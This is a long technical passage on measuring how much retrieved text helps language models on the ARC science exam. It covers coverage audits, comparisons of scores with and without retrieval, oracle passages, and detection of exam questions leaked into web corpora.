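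Another approach is to write down the facts that each question needs. In *WorldTree*, Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues (2018) did this for 1,680 questions for grades 3 to 5, with an average of 6.3 facts per explanation. They left out about 20% of the original questions, mainly because these needed spatial or mathematical knowledge that was hard to express in their format. They estimated that about 6,000 facts would be enough for existing elementary science exams, but that many more would be needed to cover every variation, such as a question about orchids instead of oak trees. A second version, described in *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021), has about 9,000 facts and explains 4,376 ARC questions.

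A few thousand well-chosen sentences can therefore support most of an elementary exam, and the ARC Corpus has 14 million. But people wrote WorldTree's facts specifically to cover its questions, and many of those facts are too obvious for a web page to mention. One question is about what would best help a tree survive a forest fire, and the answer is thick bark. To understand why, a science teacher needs only the fact that bark protects a tree, but a young child also needs to be told that fire harms living things and that a tree is a living thing. Whether a corpus covers this question therefore depends on how much the reader already knows. Researchers could search the ARC Corpus for WorldTree's facts to find out how many it contains, and of which kinds.

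Automatic counts take less work but are cruder. *EAR* (2026), a study of retrieval from school textbooks that did not use ARC, counted a question as supported if one block of text contained the right option and enough words from the question. Of 672 exam questions, 153 (23%) met this rule. *EAR* notes that nobody had checked the rule against human judgement. Such a rule misses paraphrases and facts spread over several pages, and it can count a passage that uses the right words to say something else.

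### How to audit coverage

In a coverage audit, people check a sample of questions against the corpus by hand. None of the steps is difficult, and two people could probably check 100 questions in a week or two.

1. Write down what counts at each level, with examples, and what the reader may be assumed to know. For ARC, a reasonable rule is that the reader knows what a pupil two grades lower would know. The corpus then has to supply the fact about bark, but not the fact that a tree is alive.
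2. Draw the questions at random from the set whose scores are in dispute, usually the 1,172 Challenge test questions. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *ARCADE198*, released the questions they had annotated, but a new sample is better because their annotators could skip questions.
3. Search first with the question alone, then with the question and each option in turn, to the same depth for every option. Use both keyword search and an encoder, and add a second round that starts from the best sentences of the first. Record which search found each sentence. In Jansen's data, sentences that shared a word with the answer were three to five times as likely to be highly useful as those that shared a word with the question, so searches with the options should find more.
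4. Give all the sentences for a question to two annotators in random order. Each independently assigns the highest level that the text reaches: nothing useful, topic, supporting facts, stated answer or leaked question. Supporting facts count only if they favour the right option over the others. For a leaked question, the annotators also note whether the answer is with it.
5. Report how often the annotators agreed before they discussed their differences, and publish the sentences behind each decision.
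6. Give a count and an interval for each level.

Raw agreement can mislead when nearly every question falls in the same class. If each annotator marks a random 95% of the questions as covered, any two of them will still agree on about 90% of the questions. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this chance agreement, and a table showing how often each annotator chose each level is better still.

The same problem arises if a language model does the judging. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026), a medical study, compared several models' judgements of whether answers met certain criteria with those of physicians. A judge that always said "met" would have matched the physicians' consensus 85.2% of the time. Llama-4 Maverick matched it 88.7% of the time, but recognised only 44.6% of the criteria that the physicians had marked as not met. In a coverage audit, a judge this lenient would miss many of the gaps in the corpus.

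For the interval, the Wilson formula works well even when the share is close to 0% or 100%:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the share of sampled questions that are covered, *n* is the number of questions sampled and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If 95 of 100 sampled questions are covered, the numerator is 0.969 ± 0.047 and the denominator is 1.038, so the interval runs from about 89% to 98%.

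Clark and colleagues do not give their sample size, so readers cannot calculate the confidence interval for their estimate. It would run from 76% to 99% if they found relevant knowledge for 19 of 20 questions, and from 92% to 97% if they found it for 380 of 400. Neither interval accounts for disagreement about what "relevant" means, which could easily matter more than sampling error.

The next table shows how an audit of 100 questions might turn out. The counts are invented.

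| Highest level found | Questions | Share at this level or higher | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked question | 2 | 2% | 1% to 7% |
| Stated answer | 18 | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| Supporting facts | 45 | 65% | 55% to 74% |
| Topic only | 30 | 95% | 89% to 98% |
| Nothing useful | 5 | | |

In this example, someone could truthfully report coverage of 95%, 65%, 20% or 2%. A sample of 100 is also too small to rule out rare cases. Even if the annotators found no leaked questions, the interval would reach almost 4%, or about 43 of the 1,172 test questions.

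An audit can prove that text is in the corpus but not that it is missing, because the search may have failed to find it. If the annotators judged correctly, the audit's figures are therefore minimum estimates of how much the corpus covers. A second search for the questions marked "topic only" or "nothing useful", by someone who knows the answers and has more time, would give some idea of how much the first search missed.

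## Comparing scores with and without retrieved text

A coverage audit shows which questions a corpus could help a model answer, but not whether the model could have answered them without it. To find out, researchers usually test one model on the same questions with and without retrieved text. The retrieval gain is the model's accuracy with the text minus its accuracy without it, which is called the closed-book score.

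### Four versions of the same test

Comparing only two scores leaves much unexplained, so a fuller experiment has four versions, or arms. They use the same questions, instructions, solved examples and order of options, and differ only in the text placed before the question. The scores in this table are invented.

| Arm | Text before the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No text | None | 70% |
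| Irrelevant text | Passages retrieved for an unrelated question, cut to the same length as the retrieved text | 66% |
| Retrieved text | Passages that the search returned | 73% |
| Supporting facts | Sentences that people picked by hand | 85% |

The retrieval gain here is 3 points, but it is the sum of two effects that work against each other:

$$\underbrace{73 - 70}_{\text{retrieval gain}} = \underbrace{(73 - 66)}_{\text{content of the text}} + \underbrace{(66 - 70)}_{\text{presence of any text}}$$

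Adding irrelevant text to the prompt lowers this model's score by 4 points, and replacing that text with the retrieved passages raises it by 7. The irrelevant text has to be as long as the retrieved passages because a longer prompt can lower accuracy by itself. It also has to be checked for relevance, because in school science a passage retrieved for one question may well help with another.

A better search could add roughly 12 points, the gap between the scores with retrieved text and with hand-picked facts. The model answered the remaining 15% of questions incorrectly even with the hand-picked facts, so either it misread them or reasoned incorrectly, or the facts were incomplete.

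None of these differences separates lookup from reasoning. The 7 points could come from retrieved text that contains leaked questions, states answers or gives supporting facts. If an audit has assigned each question a coverage level, researchers can calculate the gain at each level. A gain only on questions whose answers are stated in the corpus would suggest lookup.

The net gain also doesn't show how many answers changed in each direction. On the 1,172 Challenge test questions, a gain of 3 points is about 35 questions. Adding the text may have corrected 35 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 135 and spoiled 100. Researchers should report both counts, since a model in the second case depends on its text far more than one in the first.

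### How the instructions can decide the result

Many retrieval systems include an instruction to answer only from the retrieved text. Researchers can't sensibly use that instruction when they test the model without text, so they write a different one, and the two tests then differ in both the instruction and the text.

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters, or adjustable weights) on general-knowledge questions. The model got 83.7% right with no text, 77.6% with retrieved text, and none with irrelevant text, where all 147 runs produced a reply that it did not have enough information. It could answer most of the questions without text, but the instructions for both tests with text were to use only that text and to decline if it was insufficient. The instructions for the test without text were to answer from its own knowledge.

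The instructions could account for the whole 6-point drop. With retrieved text, the model declined to answer in 12.2% of runs. If it had answered from memory in those runs and been right half the time, it would have matched its closed-book score. Fasolino acknowledges that the two conditions were not strictly matched. The study also had only 37 distinct questions, so its percentages are rough.

A larger experiment varied only the instruction. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited one statement in a passage to support a particular wrong answer, then counted how often models adopted that answer on questions they had answered correctly without text. One instruction told the model to trust the documents even if they seemed mistaken, and the other let it overrule them from its own knowledge. Across 15 systems, the rate was on average 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points higher under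 the first instruction than under the second, depending on the question set. On one set, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 adopted the planted answer about 20% of the time under the first instruction and 8% under the second.

With unedited passages, which supported the right answer, the choice of instruction made almost no difference to average accuracy on that set. So the effect of an instruction depends on how good the text is. If a search returns both helpful and misleading passages, as searches of the ARC Corpus often did, the gain from retrieval could differ considerably with the wording of the instruction.

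The remedy is to use a single instruction that works in every arm, such as "Background text may appear before the question. Use it if it helps. Always choose one option." Requiring a choice also prevents a model from losing points in one arm because it declined to answer.

### How Aristo read its sentences

AI2's system Aristo made retrieved text central to the debate about ARC. In 2019 it became the first system to pass 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in New York's eighth-grade science exam, scoring 91.6%. It combined eight solvers, including the two simple ones that AI2 had used to select the Challenge Set.

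By then, solvers built on language models contributed most of the score. AristoBERT and AristoRoBERTa used BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that Google and Facebook had recently released. Clark and colleagues describe how these solvers chose an answer:

1. For each option, the system retrieved sentences from its corpus.
2. It joined the sentences, the question and that one option into a single input, with markers between the parts.
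3. The language model turned each input into one number, *z*.
4. A formula called softmax turned the numbers into probabilities, and the solver picked the most probable option.

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The models had first practised on RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension exams, and then on science questions that included ARC's own training questions.

Aristo scored about 64% on the Challenge test questions, more than twice the best score in the paper that introduced ARC. Aristo's score does not show how much the retrieved sentences contributed. Clark and colleagues tested a version that saw only the answer options, but their main results do not include a version that saw the question without retrieved sentences. They wrote that background text gave the model a chance to "read" and apply it, but that how the model really used the text was more complex and harder to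 interpret.

### What 30 failures can show

Instead, they looked at the sentences retrieved for the 30 wrong answers mentioned earlier, which they had drawn at random from AristoRoBERTa's 248 failures on 1,151 development questions.

| What the retrieved sentences offered | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No support for the right answer | 17 | 57% |
| Nothing useful, because the question was mainly about its own text | 8 | 27% |
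| Good support for the right answer | 4 | 13% |
| Good support for a wrong answer | 1 | 3% |

One of the 17 questions asked for a difference between an eagle and a pelican. No sentence in the corpus compared the two, so the search returned a rather random set of facts. One of the eight described an experiment with garlic and fungus and asked for the independent variable. A corpus is unlikely to help with an experiment that the examiner made up. In the last case, the question asked which of four objects would most likely float. The system retrieved evidence for both a table tennis ball and a hard rubber ball, and it chose the rubber one. The solver scored each option separately, so it could not compare the two.

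Clark and colleagues concluded that Aristo answers the vast majority of questions correctly if it retrieves suitable knowledge. This may be true, but a study of failures alone can't establish it, because we also need to know how often Aristo's correct answers had good support. The sample implies that about 33 of the 248 failures had good support. The table combines that estimate with two invented figures for the 903 successes.

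| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with good support | 800 of 903 | 120 of 903 |
| Wrong answers with good support | 33 of 248 | 33 of 248 |
| Accuracy with good support | 96% | 78% |
| Accuracy without it | 32% | 78% |

Retrieved support made a very large difference in case A and none in case B, where the model answered nearly everything from its weights. The failure study is equally consistent with both cases. It also covers only 30 failures, four of which had good support, so the true share with good support could be anywhere from 5% to 30%.

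Even case A would not prove that the successes came from lookup. Facts that are easy to find in a corpus also tend to be common in a language model's training text. The model might have got most of those 800 questions right without the retrieved sentences, and only a closed-book run on the same questions would show whether it could.

### Later systems and their closed-book baselines

Later papers on retrieval often include that run, at least for their baseline models. In *SELF-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) searched the English Wikipedia of 2018. In *RQ-RAG*, Chan, Xu and colleagues (2024) used the titles and preview snippets of three DuckDuckGo search results. In *Say Less, Mean More*, Riaz, Riloff and Surdeanu (2025) used the same documents as Asai and colleagues. The table gives some of their results on the Challenge test questions.

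| Model | Tested by | No text (%) | Retrieved text (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Asai and colleagues | 75.3 | 75.3 | 0.0 |
| Alpaca 13B | Asai and colleagues | 54.9 | 57.6 | +2.7 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | Asai and colleagues | 38.4 | 37.9 | −0.5 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | Chan and colleagues | 59.9 | 53.8 | −6.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned without search results | Chan and colleagues | 62.0 | 51.5 | −10.5 |
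| Llama 2 7B chat | Riaz and colleagues | 40.9 | 45.4 | +4.4 |
| Alpaca 7B | Riaz and colleagues | 34.0 | 41.2 | +7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Riaz and colleagues | 62.4 | 58.5 | −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Riaz and colleagues | 78.1 | 73.3 | −4.8 |

Plain retrieval helped these models little on ARC and often lowered their scores. In Riaz and colleagues' tests, the two models that scored highest without retrieved text lost accuracy when they were given it, while two weaker models gained.

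Llama 2 7B chat's closed-book scores differ by 19 points between two of the papers, and retrieval raises its score in one and lowers it in the other. The 19-point gap probably comes from differences in prompts and in how answers are extracted, since the papers' different corpora can't affect closed-book scores. A closed-book score from another paper is therefore nearly useless as a baseline.

A baseline can also be too low to be a useful comparison. Asai and colleagues found that the basic Llama 2 7B's score rose from 21.8% to 48.0% with retrieved text, but 21.8% is below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. A model that scores below chance is probably failing to give its answers in a usable form, and the retrieved text may have helped with that as much as with the science.

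The systems these papers introduced did better than the baselines. SELF-RAG is a version of Llama 2 trained to decide when to search and to grade each passage for relevance and support. It scored 67.3% with 7 billion parameters and 73.1% with 13 billion. It has no closed-book ARC score, but Asai and colleagues also trained a Llama 2 7B on the same questions and answers without the passages or grading, and gave it retrieved text only during the test. That model scored 65.8%. Llama 2 with retrieved text but without this training scored about 19 points below SELF-RAG, so ordinary training on questions and answers accounts for about 18 of those points. The training material included more than 2,000 questions from ARC's Easy Set, so practice on similar questions probably helped a good deal.

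RQ-RAG, which learns to rewrite or split up its search queries, scored 68.3% with text from DuckDuckGo. Its training data also included ARC questions. When Chan and colleagues changed the source of the text at test time, it scored 67.9% with Bing and 67.8% with Wikipedia. They present this as resilience, and it is, but the scores would also be similar if the retrieved text hardly mattered.

A more recent result has the same ambiguity. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) tested Corrective RAG, a method that grades retrieved passages and replaces poor ones, with Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini. The model scored 85.2% on the Challenge Set with Corrective RAG and 84.8% with plain retrieval, a difference of about five questions. The paper attributes the high scores to the model's own knowledge of science. This is plausible,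 but the comparison cannot establish it because both methods use retrieved text.

### When the text does not help

A retrieved passage can fail to help because it lacks the answer or because the model doesn't use it. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) separated these causes by giving models passages that were certain to contain the answer. It tested models of 360 million to 7 billion parameters on 756 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. The models had to write each answer rather than choose from options.

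Pandey first ran each model without text and sorted the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong. The retrieval gain then has two parts:

$$\text{gain} = (1-k)\,u - k\,l$$

Here *k* is the share of questions the model answers correctly without retrieved text, *u* is the share of the other questions it answers correctly with the text, and *l* is the share of its originally correct answers that become wrong with the text.

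Without retrieved passages, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 18.5% of the questions correctly (*k*). Passages that contained the answer corrected 14.6% of its wrong answers but made 41.6% of its right answers wrong, for a net gain of about 4 points. Passages from an ordinary search corrected 8.0% of its wrong answers and made 51.2% of its right answers wrong, for a net loss of about 3 points. In most cases where the models failed even though the passage contained the answer, they wrote something unrelated to the passage.

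The wording of the instructions does not seem to explain why scores were lower with retrieved text. In a smaller test with a 3-billion-parameter model, Pandey tried three instructions, one of which allowed the model to rely on its own knowledge. The model scored between 9.0% and 12.5% with retrieved text and 19.5% without it.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for an exam like ARC. Pandey required an exact match with the expected answer, and a more lenient rule would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. A passage also counted if it contained the answer's words, even if it didn't support the answer. And about a quarter of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures were refusals or hedged replies, which a multiple-choice exam can rule out.

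Lucky guesses complicate the comparison on a multiple-choice test. Suppose a model can answer 560 of 1,200 questions and guesses on the other 640, which have four options each. It gets 160 of the guesses right and scores 720, or 60%. If added text only makes it guess again, 120 of the 160 lucky answers become wrong and 120 of the 480 wrong guesses become right. The score is still 60%, yet the text appears to have "destroyed" 17% of the model's right answers. Comparing the retrieved-text arm with the irrelevant-text arm helps to separate this reshuffling from real harm.

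Retrieved text changes the scores of larger models less. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), a study of biomedical questions, found that retrieved text frequently lowered the multiple-choice accuracy of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Models with about 70 billion stayed within 1 or 2 points of their scores without retrieval but did not consistently improve.

Retrieved text helps most when a model lacks knowledge and can use what it reads. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) used 250 questions on fusion physics, which ordinary training text covers much less than school science. Retrieved text raised the average score of Google's Gemma 4 from 34.7 to between 48 and 50, depending on the search system. The score of OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.4 rose from 63.2 to about 64.

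When strong models work with difficult documents, search can be the main limit. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), the top four passages contained all the necessary facts for only 14% of questions. When the search found all the facts for 90% of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68%, the same as when it was given a long text certain to include those facts. GPT-5 scored 78%, compared with 82% with the long text. So Pandey's finding about small models does not apply to large ones.

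### Little left to gain on ARC

The strongest models have almost no room to improve on ARC. The best of the five that NVIDIA compared scored 97.4% without retrieved text, so retrieval could add at most 2.6 points. Some of the 31 questions the model missed may also have doubtful answer keys.

The formula above shows how much retrieval can lower such a model's score. If the closed-book score is 97%, spoiling 1% of the right answers cancels the gain from correcting 32% of the wrong ones. Real gains are also hard to distinguish from chance. If retrieved text corrected ten answers and spoiled four, the score would rise by half a point, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

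A retrieval system built on a current frontier model can score 96% on ARC whether or not its search works. To test the search, researchers need a smaller model that scores perhaps 40% to 80% without retrieved text. A model that scores about as well as guessing is not much use either. Riaz and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter model that scored 25.8% without text and 25.6% with it, probably because it could barely handle the questions in either case.

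A strong model's training data may include the exam, so the model could recall answers even without retrieved text. Riaz and colleagues excluded a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, because it scored 90% without retrieved text. They called this a clear indication of data leakage. The score alone is weaker evidence than that, since a model of this size could have learned enough school science to reach 90% without seeing the exam. Distinguishing leakage from knowledge of science requires searching the training data or testing the model on questions that were not in it.

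Retrieved text and training data can also overlap. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly what data each was trained on. They tested each model on nine question sets, including the Challenge Set, with passages taken either from web text in the model's training data or from web text outside it.

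For the models with at least 728 million parameters, retrieving text already in their training data gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of retrieving new text. Retrieval helped mostly by showing the models training text again. A retrieval gain therefore doesn't prove that the corpus contained facts missing from a model's training data.

Singh and colleagues measured this benefit in perplexity, which falls as a model assigns a higher probability to the right answer. In their data, perplexity improved more for smaller and less trained models, but accuracy on multiple-choice sets improved more for larger and more trained ones. The 72% to 92% figure may not hold for exam scores, or for models much larger than 3 billion parameters.

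### Passages chosen with the answer in hand

Researchers sometimes estimate what a perfect search could achieve by using the right answer to choose the passages, which they call "oracle" passages. Lyu and colleagues did this with CompactDS, their collection of passages, after removing paragraphs that closely matched the test questions.

For each question, a fast search returned 100 candidate passages. The researchers measured how much each passage, when placed before the question, raised the probability that the language model gave to the right answer, and kept the three that raised it most. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on the science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects.

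| Text before the question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2 |
| Top 3 passages from the fast search | 64.6 |
| Top 10 passages from the full two-stage search | 66.8 |
| 3 oracle passages out of 100 | 77.3 |

The oracle score exceeds the 74.7% that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model achieved without text. But the oracle procedure selected passages using the answer key, so its choices gave the small model information about the right option. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the small model with good passages has more knowledge than the large one has without them.

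This can work even if the passages contain no relevant science. Suppose a model is almost undecided between two options, and each of 100 useless passages nudges it slightly towards one or the other. About half will nudge it towards the right option, and the procedure keeps the three that do so most strongly. The model then answers correctly without having learned anything relevant. Some oracle passages surely do contain the missing fact, but we can't tell from the score how many.

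Lyu and colleagues present the figure as an upper bound, which is the right way to use it, though it is an estimate and not a strict maximum. They scored each passage separately, so they could miss two supporting facts that help only together, and a better passage might lie outside the 100 candidates. The figure suggests that the pool contains text that could raise the score well above 66.8%, if a search program could recognise it without the answer key.

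Chan and colleagues calculated a looser bound for RQ-RAG on ARC. Their system can follow several search paths to different answers, and they counted a question as correct if any path ended at the right option. This raised the score from 68.3% to 76.8%. With four options, however, several attempts will often include the right answer by luck.

To test how much of an oracle score comes from how the passages were selected, researchers can repeat the procedure with a randomly chosen wrong option in place of the right answer, keeping the three passages that most favour that wrong option. If the model switches to the wrong option nearly as often as it switched to the right one, the oracle score mainly reflects how easily text sways the model. If it rarely switches, the passages chosen for the right answer probably contain real evidence.

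## Finding exam questions and answers in a retrieval corpus

A retrieval gain can come from science in the corpus or from copies of the exam. To find out which, researchers have to search the corpus for the questions themselves. The work has four steps, from the cheapest to the most laborious:

1. Search for the wording of each question and record every close match.
2. Check whether the right answer is with it.
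3. Search by meaning for paraphrases of the questions that had no match.
4. Read a sample by hand, both of the questions with a match and of those without, to estimate how often the programs were wrong.

Most published searches for exam questions and answers covered text used to train language models. The same programs work on retrieval corpora, which contain much of the same text because developers build both from large copies of the web.

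### Exact matching with Infini-gram mini

*Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) describes Infini-gram mini, a program that finds exact strings in very large bodies of text. It uses a type of compressed index that biologists use to search DNA sequences. The index is 44% of the size of the text, and search time depends on the length of the query, not the size of the corpus. Liu and co-workers indexed 83 terabytes of text, which took the equivalent of 99 days on one large server.

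To check an exam question, the program takes its first 50 characters, then the 50 characters that start at the second word, and so on until fewer than 50 remain. It looks up each string and calculates the share that the corpus contains:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of the question's 50-character strings that occur in the corpus}}{\text{number of the question's 50-character strings}}$$

Liu calls a question clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious in between.

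The mineral question from the Challenge Set reads "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" It has 68 characters, counting spaces, so it yields four strings:

- "Which property of a mineral can be determined just"
- "property of a mineral can be determined just by lo"
- "of a mineral can be determined just by looking at " (with the final space)
- "a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?"

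If the corpus holds an exact copy of the question, it contains all four strings, so η is 100% and the question counts as dirty. If the only copy begins with "What" instead of "Which", the first string is missing, so η is 75% and the question counts as suspicious. If the only copy has "simply" instead of "just", a reader would still recognise the question, but all four strings are missing, so it counts as clean.

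Very short questions cause false matches. The program matched a question about where you buy vegetables, from a test of everyday knowledge, with a line in an unrelated dialogue. A string that short can easily turn up by coincidence.

### How many ARC questions are in web text

Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public web page, lists results for 1,000 of the 1,172 Challenge test questions. The Pile is a public collection of training text that ends in 2020. DCLM-baseline is a filtered selection of web pages covering about a decade, up to 2022. Common Crawl is an organisation that regularly copies a large part of the web and labels each copy by year and week.

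| Text searched | Size (terabytes) | Dirty Challenge questions |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 1.3 | 1.8% |
| DCLM-baseline | 16.7 | 34.1% |
| Common Crawl 2025-05 | 9.1 | 11.9% |
| Common Crawl 2025-08 | 8.2 | 4.0% |
| Common Crawl 2025-13 | 10.4 | 3.1% |
| Common Crawl 2025-18 | 10.5 | 3.8% |
| Common Crawl 2025-21 | 9.2 | 4.2% |
| Common Crawl 2025-26 | 8.7 | 4.8% |

An earlier version of the work reported 1.4% for the Pile and 32.6% for DCLM-baseline. Liu's running text still gives 32.6%, but the table matches the web page.

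About a third of the Challenge questions are therefore in DCLM-baseline nearly word for word. Sampling error is only about one percentage point, because the sample includes most of the test. The choice of thresholds hardly matters, because only four of the 1,000 questions fell between 20% and 80% in the developers' detailed counts for this corpus.

Liu thinks DCLM-baseline has a higher rate than the 2025 crawls because it is larger and draws on many years of crawls. A filter that selects informative pages may also favour quiz pages. The rates for single crawls depend a good deal on luck, since one page containing a whole test can change them completely. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rate went from 0.7% to 74.2% and then to 7.3% across three successive crawls. A developer who builds a retrieval corpus from web text therefore can't rely on a rate measured on a different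 crawl.

No one seems to have published a count of leaked questions in the ARC Corpus, but making one would be quick. Infini-gram mini indexed 1.4 GB of text, the size of the ARC Corpus, in under a minute. AI2 split the ARC Corpus into single sentences, so the search would have to split longer questions the same way.

### Whether the answer is with the question

The rates in the table come from matching only the question text. To find out what else was on the pages, Liu had a language model read about 850 characters around one match for each dirty question.

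| What the surrounding text contained | Pile | DCLM-baseline | Common Crawl 2025-05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, and the answer in the exam's wording | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| The question, and the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| The question without the answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Something unrelated (a false alarm) | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

These shares pool all 24 tests that Liu examined, so multiplying 82.6% by 34.1% does not show that DCLM-baseline gives the answers to 28% of the Challenge Set. By the published rates, Challenge questions make up about a fifth of the dirty questions in that corpus. In the extreme case where Challenge questions accounted for every match outside the top row, only about 40 of the 341 would have the answer in the exam's wording.

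The model may also have missed some answers. A quiz page often has its answer key at the bottom, well outside an 850-character window, but a system that opens the whole page can read the key.

A simple program that searches for the words of the right option can count a page as giving the answer when it doesn't. For example, one question from the ARC Easy Set asks for the best unit for the distance between the Milky Way and other galaxies. A page in DCLM-baseline lists the question's four options, including the right one, "light-year", but doesn't mark any of them as correct.

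### Matching sequences of words

Most other detectors compare sequences of words or tokens, known as n-grams. A 5-gram is five in a row. The general formula for overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{g} w_g \, f_g}{\sum_{g} w_g}$$

where the sum runs over the question's n-grams, *f* is 1 if the corpus contains the n-gram and 0 if it does not, and *w* is a weight. If all weights are 1, the result is simply the share of n-grams found.

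Developers have set very different thresholds for contamination. *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023) lists several. For GPT-3, OpenAI counted a single shared 13-gram as contamination. For GPT-4, it required a shared string of 50 characters. For PaLM, Google required 70% of a question's 8-grams to appear in the training data.

The next table applies four lengths to the mineral question. Word counts exclude punctuation. The question has 13 words, so it contains only one 13-gram.

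| Text on the page | 50-character strings | 13-grams | 8-grams | 5-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 6 of 6 | 9 of 9 |
| "What" instead of "Which" | 3 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 5 of 6 | 8 of 9 |
| "simply" instead of "just" | 0 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 9 |
| "Which feature of minerals can people judge by eye?" | 0 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 9 |

PaLM's rule would catch the copy that begins with "What" (83%) but not the one with "simply" (17%). Shorter n-grams are more likely to survive small changes, but also more likely to match by chance. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), a paper on Armenian language models, investigated a perfect score on 50 science questions. Fifteen of the questions shared a 5-gram with the training text, and none shared an 8-gram. No question had more than 5.9% of its 5-grams matched. The paper attributes the matches to ordinary scientific phrasing,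 which is surely right for most of them, but the result does not rule out paraphrased questions in the training text.

Exam questions are full of stock phrases such as "which of the following best explains", which can make a search flag text that doesn't contain the question. Developers have tried several ways to prevent these false matches. *MixtureVitae* (2025) removes common words, exam instructions and formatting before it forms 13-grams. It also ignores any 13-gram that occurs in both the training and test questions of an exam. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) skips n-grams that occur more than 10,000 times in its data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives more weight to rare n-grams and requires short questions to match more closely than long ones. All three approaches reduce false matches, but none helps find reworded questions, and *K2-Horizon* states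 that its search will not find paraphrased or translated ones.

Some n-gram searches found very few ARC questions. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) looked for shared 13-grams and flagged two Challenge questions in its DCLM training text and four in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. *FLUX* (2026) searched 62 million documents (about 60 billion tokens) and found 23 that overlapped with Challenge questions.

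The amount of text probably explains most of the difference between these results and Liu's 34.1%. DCLM-baseline is roughly 70 times as large as the text in *FLUX*, and a question counts as leaked if a single copy exists anywhere. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* trained small models, which need only a fraction of the full collection. The matching rule probably doesn't explain the difference, because a question that meets Liu's 80% threshold will usually also share a 13-gram, unless it is very short.

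*FLUX* found 243 documents that overlapped with any of its tests, about four in a million, and described that rate as negligible. A retrieval corpus should be judged by the share of exam questions that have a copy in it, not by this rate, because the search program picks out the one document that resembles the question. The description may be fair for training, where each document is one among millions.

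### Searching the web for exam questions

A retrieval corpus may be the live web, or a crawl too large to index. Li and colleagues avoided indexing by using Microsoft's search engine Bing. For each question they took these steps:

1. Combine the question and its right answer into one query, by filling the blank or by adding the answer at the end.
2. Search for the query with Bing.
3. Compare the query with the pages found, using METEOR, a measure designed to evaluate translations. It tolerates inserted words and different word forms but lowers the score if the order changes.
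4. Flag the question if the score exceeds 0.75 and the page's address is in Common Crawl.

They flagged 336 of the 1,172 Challenge test questions, or 28.7%. For 283 of these (84% of the flagged questions and 24.1% of the test), the page also contained the answer. This is a direct count for ARC, unlike Liu's pooled shares. The searches for all six exams in the study cost about $900.

The count is similar to Liu's for DCLM-baseline, although the two studies used different programs and different text. This makes it more likely that roughly 30% of the Challenge questions were somewhere on the web by 2023. Both figures could still be wrong. Li and colleagues checked whether Common Crawl had the page's address but not whether its copy contained the question. Their queries also included the right answer, which made the search more likely to return pages that state it, so the 84% may be too high.

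Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, and examined the extracts from the top five results. They flagged a question if the extracts contained both more than 30% of its 8-grams and the exact text of the right answer. They flagged 13.8% of the questions.

The extracts contained the answer for 25.3% of the questions, including 11.5% of all questions for which they contained too little of the question itself. Some of these pages probably stated the tested fact in their own words, which would be coverage. Others may have contained the answer only by coincidence, which happens easily with answers such as numbers. Requiring a match for both the question and the answer removes many of these false alarms, but it also misses questions that were paraphrased and answers that the extracts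 left out.

### Searching for paraphrases

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed that slight rewording can defeat exact matching. One mathematics problem says that Janet's ducks "lay 16 eggs per day". Yang and colleagues had a language model change this to "produce 16 eggs each day" and reword the other sentences similarly. The numbers and the solution stayed the same, but a search for shared 10-grams missed the reworded version. Translating a problem into another language also defeated exact matching.

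An encoder can find many such paraphrases by comparing vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{p}) = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{p}}{\lVert \mathbf{q} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{p} \rVert}$$

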